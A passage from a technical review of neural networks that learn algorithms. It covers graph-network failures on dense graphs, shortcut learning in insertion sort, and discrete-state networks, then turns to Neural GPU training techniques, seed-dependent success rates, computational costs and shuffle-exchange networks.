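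An extra input, the node's number of neighbours, triggered the floods. Every node in the chains had at least 15 neighbours, but only one of the 61,200 training nodes did. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi fixed this input at the value for eight neighbours, without retraining, all the networks were right on every test graph. Leaving the input out of training also removed the floods, as did adding 200 dense graphs to the training set. Depth alone didn't cause the floods, since all 23 networks solved mazes that take about 400 steps.

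They also tested whether the networks were counting steps. One network normally flooded at step 16. They gave it a typical value of the extra input for 32 steps and then restored the true value. A network that counts steps would flood at step 33. If only the unusual input moves the state towards a flood, the flood should come 16 steps after the switch, at step 48. The flood came at step 40. By a criterion fixed in advance, none of the six networks counted steps. This differs from the window of useful repeats in looped transformers, where every extra loop shrinks the state whatever the input.

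Some networks supplied with SALSA-CLRS, a version of the benchmark with larger and sparser graphs, do flood from nearly the same step on dense chains and on mazes. Among the networks that fitted small graphs well, 3 of 7 with one design and 1 of 10 with another did this. One of these four also flooded from step 18 or 19 on the benchmark's own 1,600-node graphs.

With the progressive loss that Bansal and colleagues designed to prevent overthinking, floods still occurred in 5 of 23 runs, compared with 6 originally. No floods occurred when the gradient was blocked between steps, so that each step learned only from its own hint. With 23 seeds, that difference could still be due to chance after correction for the number of comparisons. The same remedy also failed in 10 of 23 runs when the nodes summed their neighbours' states.

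### Shortcuts in learned insertion sort

Networks can also get good answers while largely ignoring the hints. Insertion sort builds a sorted list from left to right. Given 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, with the first three numbers already in order, it swaps the 3 with the 6, then with the 4, and stops at the 2. It then moves on to the 7.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, trained the benchmark's baseline on this task. The loss on the final answer fell quickly over 1,000 training steps, but the loss on the hints stayed high. They then applied the output decoder, which the network normally uses only at the end, to the network's state after each step. For 32 of 64 lists of 16 numbers, decoding the state after step 4 already gave the sorted list. The reference algorithm didn't finish any of these lists before step 14.

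So the network was not carrying out insertion sort. Mylonas and Spyropoulos don't identify what it did instead, but one quick method would be to count how many values are smaller than each number. Every node exchanges messages with every other, so each number can be compared with all the rest in one round, and its place in the order is that count plus one. This is a valid way to sort, but a network that counts by adding up messages may again depend on the length of the lists it trained on.

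### Discrete states

Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2025) describes a network that replaces each node's state with one from a fixed list after every round, which prevents small errors from building up. A separate part handles numbers such as distances. The network uses hard attention, meaning that each node takes its message from a single neighbour instead of a weighted mixture. The learned rule is then a finite set of transitions, much like the 200 column cases of school addition, so a person can verify it for graphs of every size by checking the transitions one by one.

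Schutz and colleagues list the method as getting 100% of whole answers right on breadth-first search, depth-first search and Prim's algorithm, all at size 64. These scores depend on supervision at each step. According to Mohsenvand, the network learns its states from the benchmark's hints at every step, receives the true states during training and runs for the true number of steps. Without hints, the network labels 79% of nodes correctly on breadth-first search.

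Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted the method to insertion sort, supplying much of the algorithm themselves. They connected each number only to its neighbours in the list, as the swaps require. They defined six states, including one for each of the two numbers being compared and one for a position with no current role. They gave the network the result of each comparison as a bit, because a learned comparison might fail on new numbers. A learned gate decides whether two neighbours swap values, and four small output layers choose each node's next state. An extra node connected to all the others signals when the current number has reached its place.

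Trained only on lists of 16 numbers, the network sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 correctly. Training supplied the correct state and value of every node at every step, plus a label for the extra node showing whether the current insertion was finished. Without that label, the network sorted no lists correctly, even at length 16. The extra node had access to all the information it needed, but didn't learn to use it without the label.

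The discrete approach also seems to suit exact procedures better than problems that call for approximation. Schutz and colleagues put Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's processor, without the part that handles numbers, into their system and trained it on minimum vertex cover. The system did much worse than a standard approximation algorithm, although it beat that algorithm when it used an ordinary message-passing processor.

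## Training a Neural GPU

A Neural GPU normally trains only on questions and answers, whereas the graph networks in the CLRS benchmark can also learn from the intermediate states of a reference algorithm. Gradient descent therefore has to find the whole procedure through 82 successive updates of the network's state, even for two 20-bit numbers. The layout of the input, the order of the examples, the size of the network and several training techniques can make this easier. Many runs still fail, and two runs that differ only in their random seed can give very different results.

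### How to write the input

Kaiser and Sutskever write each number with its lowest digit first. The lowest digit of the answer then always goes in the first cell, and a final carry only adds a digit in the next free cell. If the highest digit came first, a final carry could shift every digit of the answer by one cell, since 998 + 1 gives 999 but 999 + 1 gives 1000. They also pad the shorter number with zeros in its higher places so that both numbers have the same length.

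Arithmetic has fewer cases to learn in binary than in decimal. Each column of a sum combines two digits and a carry, which gives 8 cases in binary and 200 in decimal, and the product of two digits has 4 cases instead of 100. Decimal long multiplication was the only task the 2015 design never learned.

Price and colleagues compared three ways of placing the second number in the input. The padded format, which Kaiser and Sutskever used, adds zeros to make both numbers the same length, as in 12345+00067. The unpadded format leaves out the zeros, as in 12345+67. The aligned format puts 00067 directly under 12345, so that each cell receives two digits of the same place value. In tests on binary numbers with a small network, addition succeeded most often with aligned inputs and least often with unpadded ones. The opposite was true of multiplication, which was harder to learn with aligned inputs.

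Price and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it may come from how the digits have to move. To add two numbers, the network has to combine each digit with the one in the same position in the other number, and alignment puts these digits together before the first step. To multiply them, it has to combine every digit of one number with every digit of the other. When the numbers are placed one after the other, the network can slide the second across the first in a single direction, and every pair meets once. When they start out aligned, sliding in one direction produces only about half of the pairs, so the network has to move data both ways.

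A Neural GPU moves data only between neighbouring cells. Price and colleagues briefly tried adding an attention mechanism that could shift whole blocks of data at once, but it didn't improve the results. Alignment does part of this shifting in advance, and it helps one task and hurts another, so they concluded that such a mechanism would not necessarily help on every problem.

A layout can also build in much more of the computation. The multiplier with 321 weights, described in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, starts from a grid that already contains every product of a bit from one number and a bit from the other. The entry in row i and column j is aᵢ × bⱼ, and it belongs to place i + j of the answer. At each step, every entry outside column 0 moves one row down and one column towards column 0, so it reaches column 0 in row i + j. In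 column 0, each cell keeps the remainder of its value after division by 2 and passes the carry to the row below. For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, the grid changes as follows.

| Step | Column 0, lowest place first | Column 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| 1 | 1 2 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 1 0 2 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 3 | 1 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 |

The last row is 9. Each entry depends only on its immediate neighbours, and training converged with all ten seeds. The result isn't directly comparable with a Neural GPU's, because the layout supplies all the bit products and the network was trained on the correct next grid for random intermediate states. The layout wasn't enough by itself. Five other networks, including transformers, learned the single step perfectly from the same grids, but their accuracy fell to zero when they had to repeat it on grids larger than those in training.

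### The original recipe

Kaiser and Sutskever trained with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. They also shortened any gradient whose overall length exceeded 1, so that no single batch could move the weights very far. They added five techniques to this standard setup.

The first is a curriculum by length. The network moves on to 7-digit numbers only after it passes a threshold on 6-digit ones, such as getting 90% of answers entirely right. One batch in five instead uses a length drawn at random from 1 to 20, so the network keeps practising short cases and sees some long ones early.

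The second is gradient noise, which means adding a small random number to every component of the gradient. Neelakantan, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks*, give the variance of the noise at training step t as

σₜ² = η / (1 + t)^0.55

With η = 1, the value Neelakantan and colleagues used for the Neural GPU, the typical size of the noise is 1 at the start, 0.15 after 1,000 steps and 0.06 after 30,000. The early noise pushes the weights away from places where the gradient is close to zero and training would stall. Kaiser and Sutskever used a similar schedule but also multiplied the noise by the share of answers that were still wrong, so a network that makes no mistakes receives no noise. Noise seems to help only when the starting weights are poorly chosen. When Neelakantan and colleagues trained an ordinary 20-layer network to recognise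 handwritten digits, noise raised its average accuracy from 43.1% to 52.7% with simple random starting weights. With carefully scaled starting weights, the average was 92.1% without noise and 92.2% with it.

The third technique, dropout, sets a random share of the network's numbers to zero during training. The network then can't rely on any single number and presumably learns to store its data redundantly. Researchers had found that dropout did more harm than good when applied to the state of a recurrent network, because the state is the network's memory. If each number had a 9% chance of being set to zero at every step, only 2% would survive 41 steps. Kaiser and Sutskever kept the rates low, at 6%, 9% or 13.5%, and according to Freivalds and Liepins they also had to lower the rate in proportion to the length of the input. Without dropout, none of Kaiser and Sutskever's networks multiplied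 2,000-bit numbers correctly.

The fourth is the gate cut-off, which lets a gate reach exactly 0 or 1. Price and colleagues describe the cut-off as applying to the tanh function and say the hope was to make the network's values more "digital".

The fifth technique, which Kaiser and Sutskever call parameter sharing relaxation, addresses the depth of the computation. A single set of weights has to work at every step, so a change that helps at one step may do harm at another. They therefore start with six separate sets and use them in rotation, which lets the network do different things at different steps. A penalty then draws the sets together:

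loss = error on the answers + pull × distance of the six sets from their average

The pull starts small, and the training program multiplies it by a fixed factor each time the curriculum moves on to longer numbers. At the maximum length, the program replaces the six sets with their average and continues to train that single set. Without this technique, few networks with m = 24 fitted even the training examples for multiplication, and those that did failed on longer numbers. Almost all of the 729 runs that used the technique fitted the training data.

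### How many runs succeed

The 729 runs covered every combination of three values for each of six settings. The settings were the learning rate (the size of each weight change), the scale of the starting weights, the curriculum threshold, the noise, the dropout rate and the factor that increases the pull. Each run also had its own seed, so the grid can't separate the effect of good settings from luck. Many of the networks worked on 40-bit or even 200-bit numbers, but only a few made no errors at 2,000 bits. Averaging the outputs of five networks helped a great deal, and these groups almost always generalised perfectly on the binary tasks.

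Neelakantan and colleagues ran a search ten times as large, with 7,290 runs, to measure the effect of gradient noise. They trained Neural GPUs to multiply 20-digit binary numbers and tested them on 200-digit ones. The table shows how many runs reached each level of error.

| Error on 200-digit numbers | Runs without noise | Runs with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 28 | 58 |
| Below 2% | 90 | 159 |
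| Below 3% | 172 | 282 |
| Below 5% | 387 | 570 |

Noise doubled the number of networks with less than 1% error, a difference too large to be chance, and it helped less at looser standards. But such networks were rare with or without noise. They made up 1.6% of the runs with noise if the 7,290 runs were split evenly between the two groups, or 0.8% if all 7,290 were done both ways. When a share p of runs succeeds, the chance of at least one success in N runs is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Even at 1.6%, a researcher needs about 187 runs for a 95% chance of at least one network with less than 1% error.

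Such numbers make the recipe hard to improve, because a change that seems to help may owe its result to a lucky seed. Papazov and colleagues criticize the Neural GPU for its long recipe and say that their own networks need little more than a learning rate that falls over time. The comparison isn't quite even, because their networks also learn from the steps of the calculation. In their 2026 paper, Papazov and colleagues concede that their experiments used one seed per setting, so they don't establish that their method depends less on the seed.

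### Which techniques help on longer inputs

Price and colleagues measured how much success depended on the random seed. They trained every version of the network with about 15 seeds on each of 13 tasks, then calculated the share of runs that got more than 99% of whole answers right, separately for the training data and for much longer inputs. They also found that gradient noise was switched off in the code Kaiser and Sutskever had released, although the 2015 paper presents it as important.

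| Version | Fits training data, m = 24 | Works on longer inputs, m = 24 | Fits training data, m = 128 | Works on longer inputs, m = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70% | 41% | 99% | 53% |
| No cut-off | 58% | 29% | 99% | 45% |
| No dropout | 83% | 35% | 100% | 46% |
| One set of weights instead of six | 67% | 44% | 77% | 62% |
| With gradient noise | 72% | 43% | 100% | 53% |
| With batch normalisation | 85% | 26% | 100% | 24% |
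| Residual connections instead of gates | 20% | 16% | 91% | 18% |

Batch normalisation rescales the numbers in each layer to a standard average and spread. Residual connections add each layer's result to its input without any gates. Both are common in other deep networks but clearly hurt the Neural GPU.

Each entry covers about 195 runs, so a difference of five points between two entries can easily be chance. By that standard, the table gives little evidence for or against noise, and the separate effects of dropout and the cut-off are small, though both go in the same direction at both sizes. The evidence that size helps is somewhat stronger, since going from m = 24 to m = 128 raised the success rate on longer inputs from 41% to 53%. Increasing m further to 256 made every run fit the training data, but the rate on longer inputs stayed at 53%. Kaiser and Sutskever had found similar results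 for m from 24 to 128, although they too got the most successful networks at 128.

Many of the changes lowered training error without helping on longer inputs. Batch normalisation was the extreme case. At m = 24, it raised the share of runs that fitted the training data from 70% to 85% but lowered the share that generalised from 41% to 26%. Using the six sets of weights had a similar but milder effect. At m = 128, it raised the share of runs that fitted the data from 77% to 99%, but runs with a single set generalised slightly more often. Kaiser and Sutskever may still be right that the technique is crucial for multiplication, because the table averages over 13 tasks, most of which are probably easier. Price and colleagues say that a technique often helps on one problem and hurts performance on others.

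The same applies to noise. Neelakantan and colleagues counted how many networks did very well on a single hard task, and the noise roughly doubled that small number. An average over many tasks could easily hide such an effect.

### Decimal multiplication by way of other bases

Price and colleagues made the most progress with a curriculum over bases. Networks with m = 128 and m = 256 trained directly on decimal multiplication never reached zero training error. A network with m = 512 did, but it failed on longer numbers. They then trained the same network first on binary multiplication, then on an intermediate base, and finally on decimal. They summarise the results in words.

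| Order of bases | m = 128 | m = 256 | m = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 only | fails | fails | struggles |
| 2, then 10 | fails | struggles | struggles |
| 2, then 5, then 10 | struggles | works | works |
| 2, then 4, then 10 | works | works | works |

Replacing base 5 with base 4 as the middle base helped about as much as doubling m from 128 to 256. Price and colleagues don't say why. Base 4 may work better because each base-4 digit stands for two bits, so much of what the network learned in binary still applies, whereas base 5 has no such connection. The typical command given in *neural-gpu*, Kaiser and Price's public code for these experiments, trains one network with m = 256 on the three bases in turn, for up to 200,000 steps.

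The choice of easier tasks also mattered when Price and colleagues trained networks to multiply three binary numbers. Networks that started on this task failed to fit the training data. Networks that first learned to multiply two numbers and then three fitted the training data, but got every longer test case wrong. The best results came from varying the number of factors at random throughout training, from one up to a limit that grew with the length of the input, which produced networks that got some of the longer products of three numbers right. A plausible explanation is that the two-stage curriculum let networks learn a method that worked only for short inputs with exactly three factors, while the varied examples ruled out more such shortcuts.

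Long expressions were even harder. Price and colleagues trained a Neural GPU on binary expressions of 41 symbols that mixed addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It got 30% of answers entirely right on expressions of 201 symbols, but they had no success with the same task in decimal.

### The 2017 redesign

Freivalds and Liepins instead changed the network so that it would need fewer training techniques. They dropped the six sets of weights. With m = 96, the three banks of their single layer hold 82,944 weights, which is more than the 31,104 in the original design but fewer than the 186,624 that are trained in the original while it keeps six sets.

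The first change is to add diagonal gates. In the original design, a number moving across the grid passes through the weights and the tanh function at every step. Diagonal gates let it cross unchanged, and in training they let the error signal travel back along the same path without fading.

The second change concerns the functions σ and tanh, which flatten out gradually and so leave the weights with ever weaker signals. Freivalds and Liepins replaced both with "hard" versions, straight lines that stop at fixed limits. The hard tanh returns x itself between −1 and 1, and the nearer limit for any x outside that range. The hard σ rises evenly from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 1, and stays at 0 below and at 1 above. Outside the range from −1 to 1 both functions are completely flat, so a unit whose input is always there receives no signal from the error and can't recover. To prevent this, Freivalds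 and Liepins add a saturation cost to the loss, which Freivalds and Liepins print as

saturation_cost(x) = min(0, |x| − 0.9)

The printed formula must be a mistake. At x = 2, far outside the range, it gives 0 with no slope, so it does nothing to bring the unit back. At x = 0, in the middle of the range, it gives −0.9, so training would push units towards the centre. With max in place of min, the penalty is 0 for any x between −0.9 and 0.9 and rises steadily outside that range, reaching 1.1 at x = 2. Anyone who rebuilds the network should use max.

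The saturation cost partly works against the gates, because a gate must be fully open, at x = 1 or more, to keep a number unchanged. At x = 0.9 the gate value is 0.95, and a number that passes through 41 such gates shrinks to 12% of its size. Freivalds and Liepins weight the cost so that it totals one hundredth of the error on the answers, which lets the network open a gate fully where that helps.

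*Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* replaces the curriculum with training on all input lengths at once, adding up their losses at each step. Dropout applies only to the candidate values, so it doesn't disturb numbers that a gate is preserving, and a constant rate of about 10% works at every length. The training keeps gradient noise and uses AdaMax, a variant of Adam that limits how far a weight can move in one step. This limit allows a higher learning rate, but the paper gives the rate as 0.005 in one place and 0.05 in another. The smaller value fits the paper's statement that the rate is about five times the usual one.

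Freivalds and Liepins trained five copies of their redesigned Neural GPU on binary multiplication of up to 20 bits and tested them on 200-bit numbers. All five came close to 100% digit accuracy, and they reached 99% in about 800 steps. The original design needs about 30,000 steps. Each step of the redesign does more work because it covers all lengths, but the redesign still took much less time to train. The original reached 90% on only some runs. For that comparison, Freivalds and Liepins ran its released code mostly with the default settings, so it probably had no gradient noise.

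### What the redesign did not fix

Freivalds and Liepins tested five networks on inputs of 4,001 symbols, or two 2,000-bit numbers, which are 100 times longer than those in training. All five got more than 90% of bits right, but only two got more than 99%. These results are weaker than the claim in their introduction that all their networks handle inputs of that length with less than 1% error. Even at 99% accuracy, about 40 bits in a 4,000-bit answer are wrong.

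The best network got 19 of 1,024 answers wrong, counting any error as a wrong answer. Many of the other networks' longer answers contained errors, and most networks also made a few mistakes on short inputs, sometimes on examples from the training set. Kaiser and Sutskever's best network made no errors on numbers of the same length, but they had hundreds of runs to choose from. The redesign therefore made a typical run much better, but its best network was no better than the best original one. Freivalds and Liepins suggest that training more than five networks might yield a perfect one.

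They also removed their changes one at a time.

| Removed | Result on binary multiplication |
|---|---|
| Hard functions | Networks fit the training data easily but do badly on 200-bit numbers |
| Saturation cost | Training is unstable, never reaches 100%, and slowly gets worse after 6,000 steps |
| Diagonal gates | Training is slower and less stable |
| Dropout | Worst of the three dropout options tested |

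The hard functions made the largest difference on longer inputs. This fits the idea behind the original cut-off, which is that a value can drift over hundreds of steps if it only approaches a limit instead of stopping exactly there. It also fits Price and colleagues' finding that removing the cut-off lowered the success rate on longer inputs at both sizes.

Neural GPUs had not learned decimal multiplication in its ordinary form, although networks with m = 192 learned multiplication reliably in base 4. Freivalds and Liepins got networks to learn the decimal task by changing the input. They write each decimal digit as four bits and use separate symbols for the first bit of each group, so that the network can tell where a digit starts. Two 5-digit numbers then take 41 symbols. After training on numbers of that size, two of five networks multiplied 50-digit numbers with less than 1% error. The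 input is four times as long, which makes the computation 16 times as large. They call this the first time a network learned decimal multiplication end-to-end, since Price and colleagues had to teach theirs in other bases first. However, the binary code helps the network by supplying a decomposition of each digit that it would otherwise have to learn.

In *Neural Shuffle-Exchange Networks* (2019), Freivalds, Ozoliņš and Šostaks wrote that only Neural GPUs had learned multiplication from questions and answers alone. Their new network, which reuses the data generators and curriculum of the redesign, pairs up cells and shuffles them between layers, so that any two cells can exchange data after a few layers. Trained on up to 64 symbols, it did better than the redesign on longer addition and sorting problems. It also learned to multiply inputs of 128 symbols but failed on longer ones. In *Residual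 Shuffle-Exchange Networks for Fast Processing of Long Sequences* (2020), a later version also generalised better than the redesign on sorting and addition but worse on multiplication. Freivalds and colleagues suggest that the first version fails on longer multiplication problems because it performs only on the order of n log n operations, and there may be no simple multiplication method that needs so few.

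### How a failing run shows itself

In some failing runs, the training error never falls to zero. This happens when the network is too small for the task, as with decimal multiplication at m = 128 and m = 256, or when the task is too hard to start with, as with products of three numbers. It also happened to most of Kaiser and Sutskever's small networks when they were trained on multiplication without the six sets of weights. A researcher can detect this failure without long test inputs. Judging by the experiments, it may help to use a larger m, train on an easier task first, or relax the weight sharing.

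In other cases, the training error reaches zero but the network still fails on longer inputs. This happened with Price and colleagues' decimal network with m = 512, their networks that moved from two factors to three, and the redesign without its hard functions. At m = 256, all of Price and colleagues' standard networks fitted the training data but only 53% worked on longer inputs, so the training error couldn't be used to tell which runs had succeeded. Larger networks and more training steps don't reliably help here. Dropout, hard functions, more varied examples, a better order of tasks, averaging several networks and running more seeds each helped in at least one experiment.

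To notice the second kind of failure, researchers have to measure whole-answer accuracy on longer inputs throughout training. Freivalds and Liepins tracked digit accuracy at length 401 and saw it decline slowly after 6,000 steps in runs without the saturation cost. If researchers use such a measure to pick the best seed, they need a fresh set of long inputs for the final test, because the best of several hundred runs will look better than it is on the inputs used to pick it. Random inputs also miss some differences between seeds, such as how long a carry chain each network can handle.

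Nobody has found what distinguishes a lucky seed before training starts. Freivalds and Liepins wrote that it is not clear why some of their networks generalise and others don't, and hoped that a simpler design with faster training would make the question easier to study.

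## Counting the cost

Getting one good Neural GPU takes many training runs, and each run takes a lot of computation, as does using the trained network. The computation needed for an input depends only on its length, so 0 + 0 padded to 2,000 bits takes as much as the hardest multiplication of that length. Computation is usually measured in multiply-adds, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Convolutions consist entirely of multiply-adds, and everything else in a Neural GPU adds only about 2% more computation.

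### One run of the 2015 design

With m = 24, the two layers of three banks hold 31,104 weights, and each weight does one multiply-add per cell at every step. The grid has 4n cells and the network runs for n steps:

2 × 3 × 9 × 24² × 4n × n = 124,416 n²

Two 2,000-bit numbers make an input of 4,001 symbols, so a Neural GPU needs about 2 × 10¹² multiply-adds to multiply them. Long multiplication needs 2,000² = 4 million bit products and about as many one-bit additions.

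Because n is about twice the number of bits d, the formula comes to about 500,000 d². The network's work therefore grows at the same rate as the school method's, but the network does half a million multiply-adds for each bit product. This ratio understates the gap, since a bit product is a single logical operation. An ordinary processor multiplies 64 bits at a time and needs only about 1,000 multiplications for two 2,000-bit numbers. The gap is far larger for adding two numbers of that length, because the network does the same 2 × 10¹² multiply-adds while the school method handles only 2,000 columns.

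The grid itself causes little of this waste. Lang's bit-serial multiplier uses d cells for 2d steps, or 2d² cell updates. A Neural GPU updates about 8d cells 4d times, which is 16 times as many updates. The main difference is the amount of computation per update. Lang's cell forms at most two bit products and adds at most five bits, while the Neural GPU's cell takes 15,552 multiply-adds.

### Larger networks and the redesign

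For other sizes the formula is 216 m² n², so the amount of computation grows with the square of m. The network with m = 512 that Price and colleagues trained needs 455 times as much computation per run as one with m = 24, if both grids are four columns wide.

The 2017 redesign by Freivalds and Liepins has one column, kernels three cells long, m = 96 and a single layer:

3 × 3 × 96² × n × n = 82,944 n²

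That is two thirds of the original's cost, so the redesign saves far more in training than in use.

| Method | Multiply-adds | Two 20-bit numbers | Two 2,000-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 design, m = 24 | 124,416 n² | 2.1 × 10⁸ | 2.0 × 10¹² |
| 2015 design, m = 128 | 3,538,944 n² | 5.9 × 10⁹ | 5.7 × 10¹³ |
| 2017 redesign, m = 96 | 82,944 n² | 1.4 × 10⁸ | 1.3 × 10¹² |
| School method | d² bit products | 400 | 4 × 10⁶ |

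Writing each decimal digit as four bits makes the input four times as long and multiplies the work by 16. The decimal networks also used m = 192, which multiplies it by another 4. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers then takes 5.3 × 10¹⁰ multiply-adds, against 2,500 digit products by hand. The four-bit code adds less work than this suggests, since the network with m = 128 that learned decimal multiplication by way of bases 2 and 4 reads plain digits and still needs 3.6 × 10¹⁰. Converting the numbers to binary first would take less work than either, because the redesign with m = 96 can multiply them in that form with 9.3 × 10⁹.

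### Memory during training

A computer running a trained Neural GPU has to hold only the current state, which takes 1.5 MB for an input of 4,001 symbols. Training takes much more memory, because the gradient for a weight depends on the numbers that the weight multiplied at each update, and the program has to store them until the backward pass. An input of n symbols takes 2n updates, and each produces a state of 4 × n × 24 numbers, which makes 192n² numbers in all. At four bytes each, they take 1.3 MB for an input of 41 symbols and 12 GB for one of 4,001. The program also has to store the two gates, the candidate and the reset state, which makes the total about five times as large. Training directly on 2,000-bit numbers would therefore take about 60 GB per example, which is a practical reason to train on short inputs and hope that the network generalises to longer ones.

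Price and colleagues found that a network with m = 128 did not fit in a graphics chip's 12 GB of memory. By the count above, a network of that size needs only about 1.1 GB for a batch of 32 examples of 41 symbols. Longer inputs or larger batches could account for some of the difference, but the software probably accounts for much of it, since Price and colleagues describe a naive implementation as memory-intensive.

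They got round the limit by moving stored states to the computer's main memory until the backward pass needed them, and by using smaller batches. They also mention, but did not try, storing only some of the states and recomputing the others. With 82 updates, a program could keep every ninth state and rebuild the ones between them nine at a time, so it would hold about 18 states instead of 82. This adds roughly one extra forward pass. A backward pass takes about twice as much work as a forward pass, so the total work rises by about a third.

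Very large networks also need memory for the weights. At m = 512, six sets of weights contain 85 million numbers. The weights, their gradient and the two running averages that Adam keeps for each weight take up about 1.4 GB. Kaiser and Sutskever found that more than six sets worked better but used more memory.

They also timed a training step, in which a batch of 32 grids, each 4 × 64 × 64, took 0.6 seconds to go forward and backward through 128 layers on an NVIDIA GTX 970 graphics card. They give the input length n as 32, but 128 layers and a grid 64 cells long imply 64 symbols. If so, the forward pass takes 1.2 × 10¹¹ multiply-adds and the whole step about 3.5 × 10¹¹, so the card did nearly 600 billion multiply-adds per second. At that speed, multiplying two 2,000-bit numbers would take more than three seconds, while an ordinary processor needs only microseconds.

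### Paying for the runs that fail

If each run takes an amount of computation C and a share p of runs succeeds, each success takes C/p on average. The 30,000 training steps that the 2015 design needs for binary multiplication require at most 6 × 10¹⁴ multiply-adds, assuming batches of 32 examples and the full length of 41 symbols throughout. That would take about 17 minutes at the GTX 970's speed, although a small network would probably use the card less efficiently.

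In the large search by Neelakantan and colleagues, at best 1.6% of runs got below 1% error on 200-digit binary products. Finding one such network therefore takes about 63 runs, or 18 hours on one card. A full search of 729 runs takes nearly nine days.

Larger networks succeed more often, but the gain rarely justifies the extra computation on tasks that small ones can learn. In Price and colleagues' experiments, 41% of runs generalised at m = 24 and 53% at m = 128, averaged over 13 tasks. A run at m = 128 takes 28 times as much computation, so each success takes about 22 times as much. At m = 256 the success rate is still 53%, and each success takes four times as much computation as at m = 128. The larger sizes make sense only for tasks such as decimal multiplication, where small networks have a success rate close to zero.

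The redesign changes this calculation considerably. Freivalds and Liepins report that each run got 99% of bits right on 200-bit numbers in less than 15 minutes on a Tesla K40 card. Two of their five networks stayed above 99% at 2,000 bits, so getting one network of that quality takes about 40 minutes of training on average. That standard is much looser than error-free answers, though, and nobody has measured how many runs of the redesign it would take to get a perfect network.

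Testing can take more computation than training. Running the 2015 design on 1,024 pairs of 2,000-bit numbers takes 2 × 10¹⁵ multiply-adds, more than three times as many as the training run. A researcher choosing the best of several hundred networks can save a great deal of computation by first testing them all on 200-bit numbers, which takes a hundredth of the multiply-adds per product, and then testing only those that do well on longer numbers.

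For some goals, training many copies of a network and keeping the best is impractical. Price and colleagues trained 1,121 copies of a decimal addition network and made a rough extrapolation from the best ones. They estimated that finding a network able to carry through 1,000 digits would take 200 million runs, or about 6,500 years on one card at 17 minutes per run.

### How the work grows in other designs

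The number of steps a Neural Turing Machine's controller takes grows in proportion to n, as Price and colleagues say, but each step reads and writes the whole memory. If the memory grows with the input, the total work grows with n², as in a Neural GPU. Most of that work is reading and writing, because the controller does only a fixed amount of computation per step.

Attention compares every position with every other, so for an input of n symbols each layer computes n² scores, or a million when n is 1,000. Freivalds and colleagues wrote in 2019 that such networks train easily at lengths of about 512 but become slow and use a lot of memory beyond that. Some approximations need fewer operations, including one that groups similar positions by hashing and needs on the order of n log n.

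The triplet networks for graphs need the most computation. Each layer processes 262,144 combinations of three nodes for a graph of 64 nodes and 16.8 million for a graph of 256. For a road map with a million junctions, a single layer would need 10¹⁸. Yu and colleagues call this cubic growth the main limitation of FloydNet. Better software reduces the constant factor but not the growth. Their optimised code avoids storing a separate message for each combination, and at 256 nodes the simple version took 61.5 times as long and used 31.6 times as much memory.

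### Shuffle-exchange networks

Freivalds and colleagues looked for a design that could connect distant cells in fewer than the n steps a Neural GPU needs. They took the wiring from packet-routing networks, which send messages between many computers through layers of simple switches.

The network has n = 2ᵏ cells, each with a k-bit binary address, and it alternates exchange layers with shuffle layers. In an exchange layer, neighbouring cells form pairs, and each pair can swap its contents, which changes the last bit of each swapped item's address. In a shuffle layer, every item moves to the address obtained by rotating the bits of its current address one place to the left. This puts a different bit in last position, where the next exchange layer can change it.

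With eight cells, an item can travel from address 000 to 111 as follows:

1. An exchange moves it to 001.
2. A shuffle moves it to 010.
3. An exchange moves it to 011.
4. A shuffle moves it to 110.
5. An exchange moves it to 111.

Any item can reach any address in k exchanges, or 12 for 4,096 cells, whereas an item in a Neural GPU might have to pass through 4,095 cells one by one. Two items can still need the same place at the same time, but adding a mirror image of the network, with the shuffles reversed, solves this. The combined network, called a Beneš network, has 2k − 1 exchange layers and can carry out any rearrangement of the items.

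The neural version replaces each switch with a small gated unit that reads both cells of a pair and writes both. By default the unit either keeps the two cells as they are or swaps them, and training can make it compute something else. The layers within each half use the same weights, so the network can grow with the input. Each unit takes 16 m² multiply-adds, and there are n/2 units per layer, which gives

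8 m² × n × (2 log₂ n − 1)

With m = 96 and n = 4,096, this is 6.9 × 10⁹ multiply-adds, compared with 1.4 × 10¹² for the redesigned Neural GPU with the same m. At 64 symbols the ratio is only about 6.5, so the advantage matters mainly for long inputs. Freivalds and colleagues ran their network on two million symbols in about 5 seconds. At the same number of multiply-adds per second, the redesigned Neural GPU would need more than three days. In their tests, memory use stopped the redesigned Neural GPU at 16,000 symbols, although a program that kept only the current state would need about 6 MB for that length.

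The small number of operations may also be why the network fails on longer multiplication problems. Practical fast methods, based on the Fourier transform, take slightly more than n log n operations. The one known method that needs only n log n, which Harvey and van der Hoeven published in 2019, is faster only for numbers far too long to occur in practice. Freivalds and colleagues also tried giving the network more layers, on the order of (log n)², which came to 113 exchange layers for 256 symbols, but it generalised no better. They suspect that the training lengths were too short for the network to distinguish (log n)² growth from growth in proportion to n.

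The next version has a simpler unit without gates. *Residual Shuffle-Exchange Network for Fast Processing of Long Sequences* (Draguns, Ozoliņš and colleagues, 2020) reports that it trains about four times as fast as its predecessor and runs about twice as fast. Both units take 16 m² multiply-adds at equal m, so the count alone doesn't explain the speedup. The new network needs fewer training steps, reaching near-zero error on 64-symbol multiplication inputs in about 20,000 steps instead of 200,000. It still multiplies reliably only up to about twice the training length.

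### Two exact methods from 2026

Two recent systems get long arithmetic right after training on the steps of the calculation, but both need many steps to do it. The first, from Papazov and colleagues, is an agent that sees one cell of a grid at a time, writes a symbol and moves. It takes 50,070,010 steps to add two 5,000-digit numbers made up of 9s. That is about 10,000 steps per column, the length of a walk from one number to the other and back. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers made up of 9s takes 15,012,991 steps. The counts are the same for binary numbers made up of 1s.

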